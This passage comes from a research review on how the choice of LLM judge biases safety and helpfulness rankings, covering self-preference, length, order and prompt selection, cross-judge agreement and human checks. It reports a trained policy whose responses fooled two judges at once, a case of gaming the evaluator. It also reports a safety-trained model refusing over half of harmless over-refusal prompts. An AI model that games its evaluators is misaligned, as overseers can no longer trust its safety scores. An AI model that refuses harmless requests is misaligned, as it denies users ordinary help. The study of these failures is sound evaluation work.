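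*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the correction matters. The study used four families of open models and never had a judge score its own responses. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers over other families' by 16.0 points, while the Yi judge showed almost no preference for Yi's. But most judges rated Qwen's answers the best in the panel and Yi's the worst. Comparing judges on the same answers removes the effect of answer quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other three gave them 42.1%. Both judges were therefore biased towards their own family by 7.6 points.

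The average bias across the four families was 6.7 points, and it remained after controlling for answer length, general style and human judgements of quality. Familiarity seems to explain part of it, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge per token, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025), however, found the bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly at all in two older Claude models, and found the opposite in Llama 3 8B.

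A difference of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps that papers report. In the AlpacaEval 2 ranking that Awuni and colleagues examined, neighbouring models in the top ten were typically 1.09 points apart. The bias should mostly cancel out when two methods start from the same base model, but it may not if one of them trains on responses from a model in the judge's family.

#### Length, style and order

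Suppose a judge decides 80% of comparisons on merit and picks the longer answer in the other 20%. A method whose answers are equally good but always longer would win 60% of the time. Safety judges have similar weaknesses. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in style raised, by up to 24 percentage points, the share of harmful responses that a judge missed. A training method can therefore change its safety score by changing how harmful answers are written.

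Even the order of the answers can change the judge's verdict. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two responses, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. They ran every comparison in both orders and counted these pairs as ties. This removes the advantage of position but also discards any real preference in more than half the data.

#### Choosing the prompt afterwards

After seeing the results for all twelve wordings, a researcher could report only the one that favors their preferred model. One wording makes Claude look safer than GLM-5, at 19.4% against 26.6%, while another favors GLM-5, at 15.0% against 16.8%. Both prompts are reasonable, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious. A researcher may also bias the comparison unintentionally by revising a judge prompt until the verdicts "look right" while knowing which method produced which answer.

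Jiang's audit is a good model for preventing this. Jiang fixed the analysis plan and code before each confirmatory test, used new random seeds, and published every version of the plan, along with the tests that failed or were inconclusive. Fixing the plan in advance stops the results from influencing the choice of evaluator, though it doesn't make that evaluator accurate.

### When several judges agree

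In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a safety ranking can stay the same when the judge changes. They trained models to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Before replying, the model assesses the user's intent and states a decision, such as "comply" or "refuse". One training reward, called self-verified, depends on whether the stated decision matches the known nature of the conversation, so it needs no judge. The other depends on whether a judge, the HarmBench-13B classifier, rates the reply as safe.

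GPT-5 mini judged the replies for the main results. Ma and colleagues then rescored the replies with five other judges on five safety benchmarks, giving 25 pairs of judge and benchmark. On Qwen3-8B, the self-verified reward came first or second in all 25, and first outright in 22. The judge-based reward fell outside the top two in 9.

Ma and colleagues describe all five judges as held out, but HarmBench-13B supplied the judge-based reward, so only four were held out for that reward. The results weakly suggest that the overlap helped. Averaged over the benchmarks, the judge-based reward trails the self-verified one by 2.5 points under HarmBench-13B and by an average of 4.6 points under the other four judges. But the gap is even smaller under Llama-Guard-3, which wasn't used in training, so the difference may be due to chance.

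The judges agreed far less on how many replies were safe. On CoSafe, one of the benchmarks, StrongREJECT's judge rated 31.5% of the untrained model's replies safe, while Llama-Guard-3 rated 97.3% of the same replies safe. Two of the rival methods, MTSA and MUSE-D, also swapped ranks depending on the judge. As in Zhang's experiment, changing the judge preserved large differences between methods but not small ones.

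All 25 combinations concern the same trained model, so they are not independent confirmations. On Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, the judge-based reward was the safer of the two, averaging 92.9% against 90.4%. The judges aren't independent either. If five judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the noise only as much as 1.7 independent judges would.

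Errors that judges share matter most when a model has learned to exploit them during training. Liu and colleagues' policy did well with both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 because the same responses misled both judges, so checking the result with a second judge would have supported the wrong conclusion. Agreement across judges is more convincing for a method that trained without one, such as the self-verified reward, because training gave the model no direct incentive to learn what judges overlook.

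Human ratings are a better check on errors that judges share. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), language models supplied both the training reward and the evaluation. The three authors rated 150 responses without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had rated them. The judge's agreement with the authors was 0.786, close to the authors' agreement with each other (0.807). But the judge tended to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than the authors did, so they trust its ratings for tracking changes during training but not for measuring the absolute level of harm.

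A frontier depends on the helpfulness measure as well as the safety judge. Ma and colleagues plot safety against a helpfulness score that averages a conversation rating with the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answers. On that plot, the self-verified reward dominates four rival methods on Qwen3-8B. They also report a second over-refusal test, XSB, on which the self-verified model refused 56.8% of the prompts, compared with 15.6% for the untrained model. If XSB replaces XSTest, the helpfulness score is 58.4 for the self-verified reward, 58.9 for MUSE-D and 59.7 for DPO. Those differences are too small to rank the three on helpfulness, but the self-verified reward no longer dominates MUSE-D or DPO, even if every judge rates it safer.
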